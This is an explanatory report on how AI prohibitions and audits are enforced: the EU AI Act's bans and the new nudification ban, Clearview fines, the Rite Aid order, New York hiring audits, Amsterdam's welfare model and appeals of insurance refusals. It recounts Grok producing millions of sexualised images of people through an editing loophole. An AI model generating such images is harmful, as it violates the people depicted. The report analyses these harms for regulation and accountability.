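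A ban on "mass surveillance" is harder still to apply. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for it, and the organisers of the global call for red lines include it among their examples. An agency that films and identifies everyone in a city centre is plainly conducting mass surveillance. But another agency might buy a million people's location records from a data broker and have a model pick out those who visit a mosque. It has collected nothing secretly and may have broken no law. Whether it has breached the ban depends on whether surveillance means gathering data or drawing conclusions from it, and on how many people make a "mass". If the contract does not settle these questions, the parties will argue about them after the fact, and only if the supplier finds out about the use.

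EU legislators avoided the phrase and banned particular techniques, such as scraping faces from the internet and live facial recognition by police. These are easier to recognise, but such precise bans leave gaps. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, with Budapest Pride as the obvious target. Digital rights groups argued that this breached the AI Act because police could get results while a march was still going on. If officers instead submitted still images for later comparison, the ban on "real-time" recognition might not apply, though marchers would probably feel just as watched.

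### Testing a model and catching a user

A developer can test a capability before release, without waiting for someone to misuse the model, because the capability is a property of the model itself. To find out whether a model gives real help with making a pathogen, testers can set it tasks, have experts grade the answers, and compare the results with what a novice achieves using a search engine.

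Whether a use is forbidden also depends on the person, purpose and place. Software that labels a face "anxious" does the same calculation in a psychology laboratory as in a job interview, so testing the software cannot show how it will be used. An employer breaches the ban only when it runs the software on applicants, and by then it has already assessed some of them.

The EU reduces this difficulty by also forbidding companies to sell software for the banned purpose. A regulator can read a supplier's brochure or buy the product without waiting for an employer to use it. But a supplier may advertise an "engagement score" without explaining what it measures, and the regulator then has to find out.

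*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments outside the United States and China handle this choice. It covers laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in jurisdictions including the EU, Britain, India and Kenya, but leaves out defence and national security. Of the 127 prohibitions it identifies, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result however it came about.

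In principle, then, most of these prohibitions can be enforced only after someone has misbehaved. But the capability prohibitions are weaker in practice. Only about a fifth are legally binding, compared with about half of the use bans, and they are somewhat less likely to specify a way to detect a breach. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a tester would not know what result counts as a failure.

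The wording of the rules also varies too much for one test to work in several countries. To prevent people from losing control of AI, the United Arab Emirates has ethics principles against systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. New South Wales asks for kill switches and limits on self-replication, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. A model could satisfy one of these requirements and fail another.

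Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research examine some leading models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, and they often have only days to do it. Users then have months to find what the testers missed. If testers don't find an ability, that is therefore good evidence that it is not easy to bring out, but weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

According to Schwab and colleagues, 56% of the prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Those that do provide for detection most often rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. Only about eight of the 127 prohibitions name an outside monitor. The strictest prohibitions are the least likely to provide for detection, with no mechanism for it in 27 of 39 absolute bans.

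These figures are based on what governments wrote and don't measure what their officials do. Many absolute bans are in criminal statutes, which rely on victims to complain and police to investigate. This can work for a victim who finds a fake nude picture of herself online, but it works much less well for a job applicant, who sees only a camera and a friendly recruiter.

### The Commission's search for gaps

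The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. For its first review, published in May 2026, the European Commission took 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They covered the period from January 2024 to May 2025. Officials sorted them by the rules that might apply:

| How the Commission sorted the incidents | Approximate share | Examples |
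|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses |
| Probably covered by the Act's rules for regulated products | 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Probably covered by transparency rules, or hypothetical | 10%, by subtraction | Unlabelled deepfakes; risks that had not yet harmed anyone |
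| Examined closely in relation to the bans | 20% | Sexual deepfakes, scams, emotion recognition at work |
| Examined closely in relation to the high-risk list | 10% | CV scanning, wrongly flagging people for benefit fraud |

The officials therefore closely examined about 30% of the incidents, or more than a thousand. They did not count how many would have breached a ban, and for some they could not tell. The database gathers incidents automatically, mostly from press reports around the world, and publishes only short summaries. A summary may record that a firm analysed its workers' faces, but not whether the software inferred emotions, which is illegal, or detected fatigue, which is not. The database also omits incidents that journalists never discovered. It is useful for finding kinds of harm that the law had missed, but not for measuring how often companies break the law.

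The officials would recommend a new ban only if a practice seriously undermined EU values or fundamental rights without being on the existing list, and if other EU laws left a gap. Sexual deepfakes met the first condition. The officials decided that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not already cover them, because those bans concern systems that push people into harmful behaviour. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a woman harms her without influencing what she does. Even a standard as broad as "significant harm" did not cover this, because legislators had tied it to influencing people's behaviour.

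The Commission also received 547 replies to a public consultation in the summer of 2025. Companies sent 150 of them and civil society organisations 56. Slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed additional bans. Most did not want to remove any, but the Commission counted people who skipped the question as content with the list. Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to settings such as migration control. The Commission declined for now, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient there, although nobody could have produced that evidence because those rules do not yet apply.

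National governments were cautious too. At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to change the bans, arguing that they had too little experience of them.

### From the Grok images to a new ban

They soon changed their minds after events involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, which the social network X offers to its users. An update to Grok's image editor created a loophole that let people make obscene pictures of others, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026.

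Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The AI Act would have been of little use, because it did not ban such images and the powers to enforce it had not yet taken effect.

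By late February, governments were discussing a new ban as part of the law that postponed the high-risk rules. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported the idea but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, the day the European Commission published *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Commission's review, which identified the gap, appeared thirteen days later.

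EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the annual review instead. The complaint about haste has some merit, but the review was a poor alternative. Its incident data ended in May 2025, seven months before the Grok scandal, and already showed the problem. The Commission then took almost a year to publish its findings, and a ban would still have required new legislation. By reacting to the scandal, legislators had a ban in force within eleven months.

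The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December. The ban combines a rule with a standard. In the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, the rule covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The preamble lists the body parts concerned and excludes cartoons and edits that do not make an existing picture more revealing, such as a new background.

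Because the ban is so precise, it does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the new ban would not have covered some of the pictures that prompted it. Victims would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy.

Providers of general image software need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, called the result an "outright ban". That description fits an app designed to undress people, but for a general image generator the ban is closer to a safety requirement.

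A regulator could test for a breach by giving the system photographs of consenting volunteers and a thousand different requests to undress them. If the system complied 300 times, the outcome would clearly be reproducible. It would be much less clear if the system complied once, though at that rate a system receiving a million such requests a day would still produce a thousand images. Under the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but it specifies no rate. Testing for child abuse material is more delicate, because making such images is normally a crime even for a tester. The ban therefore allows tests where national law provides a defence.

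Users breach the ban only if they intend to make such material. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but a developer that has released a model for public download cannot withdraw the copies. According to the preamble, what is reasonable depends on how a company distributes its system.

Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Until the Commission finishes, providers have to judge for themselves what counts as an adequate filter.

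### Who can punish a breach of Article 5

Authorities gained the power to enforce the bans on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those of the EU's own institutions.

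The AI Office oversees Grok on both grounds. A national authority oversees a small firm's interview software that runs on another company's model, as well as the employer that uses it. This division seems sensible, since a national inspector can visit an employer more easily than an official in Brussels can. But it means that job applicants depend on authorities that some countries have been slow to set up.

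The maximum fine for breaching a ban is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. An employer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €35 million, since 7% would be only €14 million. A software firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. This protects small firms from ruin, but small firms also make many of the apps that digitally undress people. Each member state decides whether and how far authorities may fine public bodies such as the police.

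Under the amended Act, the AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. If a company offers suitable commitments, the Office can make them binding and close the case. This may stop a harmful practice sooner than a long dispute over a fine would. But the Office may then never decide whether the company broke the law, leaving other companies unsure what standards such as "reasonable and adequate" require.

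The law firm WSGR reports that the Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with providers of general-purpose models, and may use formal powers if this fails. People can report suspected breaches through an online complaint tool, and those who work with providers can use a separate whistleblower tool. Whistleblowers may matter more, because an engineer, unlike an applicant, knows what the interview software measures.

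No authority had publicly confirmed a fine or a formal finding of a breach under Article 5 by early December 2026. Website reports of AI Act fines from 2025 or early 2026 cannot be right, because the enforcement rules did not yet apply. The Commission's investigation of X concerns a different law. Four months is too short to call the bans a failure, since complicated investigations usually take years. During the eighteen months before August 2026, people could in principle have asked a national court to stop a banned practice, but only if they knew about it and could afford a lawyer.

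### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

European authorities had already tried to punish one of the practices on the AI Act's list. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs that it had copied from the internet without asking anyone. It sold access mainly to police forces. Data protection authorities found this illegal under the GDPR or its British equivalent:

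| Country | Date | Fine | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Overturned in 2023; a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | No known payment |
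| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued breaches | No known payment |

The four EU countries fined Clearview more than €95 million in total. Clearview argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. It also had no known assets there for an authority to seize, and American courts do not readily enforce foreign regulatory fines. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, hoping that the risk of arrest while travelling would have more effect than the fines. The Dutch authority had already said it would examine whether the directors were personally liable.

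A higher maximum fine would not have changed much, because a company that ignores the GDPR's €20 million can also ignore the AI Act's €35 million. The Act's ban on scraped face databases makes Clearview's conduct more clearly illegal but does not make a fine easier to collect.

Authorities have had more success with organisations inside their own territory. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview's service unlawfully. If no European customer can safely buy the product, the company loses that market even without paying a fine. But its database still contains Europeans' faces, and police elsewhere can search it.

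In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies throughout the United States. The Illinois court could enforce that agreement because it had jurisdiction over Clearview, so one state's law restricted the company's business more than four European fines had.

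This is mildly encouraging for the employer's applicants, because an employer with offices and bank accounts in the EU would find it hard to avoid paying a fine. But its breach is much harder to discover than Clearview's, which journalists had described in detail before any regulator acted. Victims of foreign apps that undress people can often see the images, but the company may be impossible to reach. In that case, blocking the app or removing it from app stores would probably achieve more than fining its maker.

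### The order against Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Rite Aid under a broad standard on unfair business practices, not a specific ban on facial recognition. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other misconduct. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search her or tell her to leave.

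The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy, using poor-quality photographs and not training its staff properly. The system produced thousands of false matches, and more of them in areas with many Black or Asian residents. In one case, employees stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl. In another, one person's database entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops across the country. No single customer could have seen that pattern, but investigators could because they had the power to demand Rite Aid's records.

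The five-year ban, which Rite Aid accepted in a settlement in December 2023, covered security and surveillance. The company also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had developed from them. These measures dealt directly with the practice, so the company could not treat them as a cost of doing business, as it could a fine. A standard also suited the case well, because the FTC could act even if Congress had not foreseen this use of the technology.

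But the FTC's ban came too late to end any current use. Most customers had not known what the cameras were for, and Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, more than three years before the ban, when the news agency Reuters was investigating it. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban still to run.

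## Are required tests carried out, and do they find the harm?

According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition for eight years without properly testing whether it recognised the right people. A law can require such tests, but organisations may ignore the requirement, or they may test and still miss the harm. Stricter enforcement helps only with the first problem. If the prescribed test is poor, making every employer carry it out will produce more reports that miss the harm. New York City's law on hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, has run into both problems.

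### Which employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour per employer looking for a bias audit and a notice that software would assess applicants. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

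An employer with no audit on its website has not necessarily broken the law, so the study cannot support the conclusion that about 95% of the employers did. The employer may not use a hiring tool at all. It may use one but have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more, which takes the tool outside the law. It may have been waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may have broken the law, out of ignorance or because publishing seemed risky. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about warehouses or restaurants.

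A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but the law doesn't cover all such software.

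Employers must disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. Employers also cannot legally keep using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, yet the researchers found a follow-up 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using their tools.

The definition of a covered tool makes it easy for employers to avoid the audit. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, an adviser said several clients had put their audits aside after the city settled the definition in April 2023, because they believed their staff had enough say in the decisions. An employer with a bad result also has a financial reason not to publish it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of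 0.60 would help the applicant's lawyer.

### How the city enforced the law

The risk of even that fine was small at first. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

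DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received two in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). It had testified to the City Council that it took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant who never sees a notice has no reason to complain. People who did try to complain may not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP.

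Enforcement has probably become more serious since then. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine outlined a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, in a speech the week before a council hearing on AI in October 2026. Council members have proposed an office to handle complaints about AI, and the council has ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

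It is too early to know whether employers have changed their behaviour. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law when they published in June 2025. DLA Piper expects closer scrutiny, and so do Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But law firms and firms that sell bias audits have an interest in telling employers to expect it.

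### Canadian and American government bodies

In Canada, too, people outside government cannot easily tell how many automated tools should have had an impact assessment. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. At the time, the federal government had published only about twenty assessments. The difference does not show how many required assessments are missing, because many of the tools, such as chatbots and research software, make no administrative decisions and so need none.

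The omission was clear in one case. The Globe and Mail reported in February 2021 that the Department of National Defence had used two companies' AI tools to recruit executives without completing the assessment. One of the tools was Knockri, the interview software that the Treasury Board Secretariat assessed for its own pilot.

US federal agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements for high-impact AI. The Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses, published in January 2026, included Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration officers use in the street. The department described the app as high-impact and already deployed, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement's entry showed that the app's impact assessment was still in progress. This was not necessarily a breach, since the deadline had not passed, but an assessment finished after deployment can't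 inform the decision to deploy.

Agencies have often received extra time. In 2024, under the Biden administration's version of the rules, they listed about 350 uses that could affect rights or safety, and about 200 of these had extensions of up to a year. The current rules require agencies to publish summaries of any waivers, so outsiders can find out which requirements an agency has set aside. Agencies don't have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't find out how well they have met the other requirements.

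### What New York's audits could detect

Even if every employer in New York published an audit, applicants would learn less than the law's supporters hoped. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. Both results can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues needed only one low ratio to count an audit. All the low ratios in their sample came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so comparing only men and women would have revealed none of them.

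The audits find some disparities but probably miss many others. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. If they instead resembled the other applicants in race and sex, the figure falls to 28%, still far more than the published ratios indicate.

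Some audits tested almost nothing. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate. A more diligent inspector might have challenged these audits, but the rule does not specify what test data must look like.

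The largest study of real decisions suggests that even good data can mislead if the auditor pools it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers had used the company pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. A model trained on how an employer's current staff played the games then recommends or does not recommend each applicant.

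This company tried to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers confirmed this for seven models in a study that the company funded. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found statistically significant ratios below 0.80 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. About a quarter of Black candidates' applications went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more applications would have gone forward.

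New York's rules allow data from different jobs and employers to be combined, so an auditor who followed them could have reported only the 0.90 figure. Stricter enforcement of the rules would not have prevented this. Most applicants in the study did not state their race, and the study did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so it cannot show that the disparities were illegal.

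Bommasani and colleagues also looked for people whom the software rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than chance would produce. They then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so the software did not shut any of them out of the whole market. But to be almost certain of one recommendation, an applicant would have to apply for about 25 suitable positions, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

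### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A test on old data can also fail because new applicants differ from past ones. Amsterdam discovered this when it built Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications an official should investigate. Other public bodies had been much less careful. Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency admitted that it had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

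Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier claims. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and avoided postcodes because they can indicate ethnicity. It chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its scores, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. An employee would examine any application the system flagged. The city also consulted academics, a consulting firm and a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

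The main measure of bias was how often the system flagged people who had done nothing wrong. In early tests, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, although it had no data on nationality. The city then changed how much weight each group's past cases carried in training. When the city tested the new version on past cases, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government systems, the city cited its bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach.

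In spring 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in a different direction, with the system now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later analysed the data and found that the system also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city's documents had not mentioned. Lighthouse found that the system was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000 excluding consultants' fees.

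The past investigations were a poor guide because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data recorded findings only about people they already suspected. Reweighting could balance the errors within that sample but could not make it resemble the people who applied in 2023. Chance may also explain part of the reversal, since 1,600 applications include only a modest number of wrongly flagged people in each group.

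An employer faces the same problem if it tests a CV ranker only on people it interviewed in earlier years. The test is still worth running, since Amsterdam's test found the first bias before it affected anyone. But a good result justifies a limited live trial, not a full launch. During the trial, staff should keep assessing every application themselves so the employer can compare their assessments with the ranker's.

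Amsterdam tested, published and stopped without being forced to. The city was careful and fairly honest, but its test on past data still missed the harm, which the live pilot found. The pilot also showed how well the system did its job, which New York's audits do not cover.

### Conflicting results for language models

Researchers have tested language models for hiring bias by giving them CVs that are nearly identical except for the name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan published an influential study in 2024. Jiafu An and colleagues, David Rozado, and Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported larger or more realistic tests in 2025, with conflicting results.

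| Study | Models | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three open models that match CVs to job descriptions | 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations | White-associated names favoured in 85% of tests; women's names in only 11% |
| An and colleagues | Five, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta | About 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs | Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men; differences of about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired |
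| Rozado | 22 language models | Pairs of CVs for 70 occupations | The woman chosen in 57% of pairs |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | CVs with realistic details about the employer | Black and female candidates favoured, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates |

The results disagree partly because the models were given different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan's models measured how similar a CV was to a job description, while the others scored candidates or chose between them. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, so none of the figures is a reliable guide to the systems an employer would buy at the end of 2026. The finding that results change easily is more lasting than the figures.

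Small changes to the instructions can create a bias or hide it. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when they used simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When they added the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, bias appeared, and the warnings against discrimination no longer removed it reliably. The strict limit may have mattered because it made more candidates borderline, so a slight preference could change the outcome. In Rozado's tests, the models chose whichever candidate came first in about 63% of pairs, and this order effect was larger than the effect of the candidate's sex.

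A new version of a model can behave differently because its developer has changed the training data or trained it harder to avoid discrimination. Training against discrimination might overshoot, which would explain why some of the newer models favoured the groups that older ones had disadvantaged. But this is a guess, since developers publish little about that training.

Results also vary by job, because models learn to associate occupations with groups of people and because employers look for different qualities. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics models, which did not read CVs, had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about 17% of computing and mathematical positions but 3% of sales positions.

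An employer therefore has to test its own set-up and cannot rely on a published audit of the model inside its screening tool. New York requires an audit only once a year, and a supplier might change its model several times between audits.

Many of these effects are also too small to bring an impact ratio below 0.80. A paired test with enough CVs could detect them, but New York's rules do not require one.

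### Do the tests change what organisations do?

Amsterdam's decision to stop is the clearest example of a test ending a project, but it is hard to say how typical that decision was. Canadian departments publish the final assessment shortly before launch, so if a department abandons a project because of an early draft, there may be no public record of it. Published assessments could therefore make the process look less effective than it is.

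There are a few examples of change in New York, not all of them encouraging. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in the city to comply with the law. Another published an audit with impact ratios below 0.80 for two groups, then removed it from its website. It may have stopped using the tool, or only stopped publishing the results.

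Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, worked on that study and on a companion study based on interviews with people in the audit industry. Wright and colleagues report that, according to some auditors, clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish it. Some auditors also believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths benchmark. These are the impressions of people who sell audits, but they fit the suspicion that the published results are better than the unpublished ones. The auditors did carry out the unpublished tests, which may well have found the harm, but the clients did not meet their duty to publish, and the city was not enforcing it.

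Older research on privacy assessments helps explain why the same requirement can have such different effects. In 2008 the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US government departments that the same law required to assess the privacy risks of their plans to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department assessed its new passports only cursorily. The Department of Homeland Security examined its border programme much more thoroughly, which Bamberger and Mulligan attributed largely to its chief privacy officer, who had expert staff, some independence and enough standing to influence decisions. Amsterdam's alderman also had the authority to end the project. A human resources manager who has already paid for a CV ranker may lack the authority to abandon it and have little wish to find a reason to do so.

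## Do objections and remedies correct wrong decisions?

If a bias audit misses a flaw in CV-ranking software, the employer may not learn of it unless rejected applicants object. Employers rarely publish how many applicants object or how many objections succeed. The figures are much better for American health insurance, where federal rules require insurers to report appeals.

### Appeals against refusals of medical care

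In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. The insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, so it can save money by refusing to pay for treatment. For many expensive services, the doctor has to get the insurer's approval first.

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. They fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, while about 3.6 million were not appealed.

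KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 six of the largest insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. Unlike the earlier figures, these leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so they do not show that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so 2024 is still the latest year with an appeal rate.

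A patient can win an appeal and still suffer from the delay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that in June 2024 insurers refused 12% of requests to move patients to skilled nursing facilities, often after a hospital stay. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. But the patients, many of them in hospital, waited about six days for a decision on their appeal, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*.

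### What a reversal rate leaves out

It is tempting to conclude that if insurers reverse 80% of appealed refusals, about 80% of all refusals must be wrong. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they appeal are not typical. In this invented example, two insurers have the same appeal and reversal rates, and every appeal reaches the right result:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
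|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed on appeal | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, but never appealed | 45 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| All wrong refusals | 125 | 800 |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 12.5% | 80% |
| Share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected | 64% | 10% |

The published rates would not distinguish the two insurers. A reversal also does not prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have added a missing document.

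Finding the true error rate requires examining a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined such a sample from one week in June 2019. Its reviewers estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Within three months, insurers had corrected mistakes in only 3% of all refusals, so roughly three-quarters of the wrong refusals still stood. In the sample, insurers had reversed every wrong refusal that someone appealed, but too few people appealed.

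A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth confused the two rates. It alleged that nH Predict, an algorithm used by the company's subsidiary naviHealth, had an error rate of 90%, on the grounds that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

These statistics do not show that AI made the refusals. The news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth uses AI to assess patients' needs, and insurers reversed 97% of its nursing-facility refusals on appeal. But the reversal rate for all insurers was almost as high, and the published findings do not separate AI decisions from human ones. In the 2019 sample, the watchdog blamed insurers for applying stricter medical criteria than Medicare's and for demanding unnecessary documents.

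When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, a safeguard that employers could copy. The watchdog has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully the first time. KFF found that in two other programmes without automatic outside review, insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. The programmes differ in other ways, but the watchdog's explanation is plausible.

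### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Many organisations have a person check each AI recommendation instead of waiting for an objection. Experiments suggest that these reviewers often miss errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

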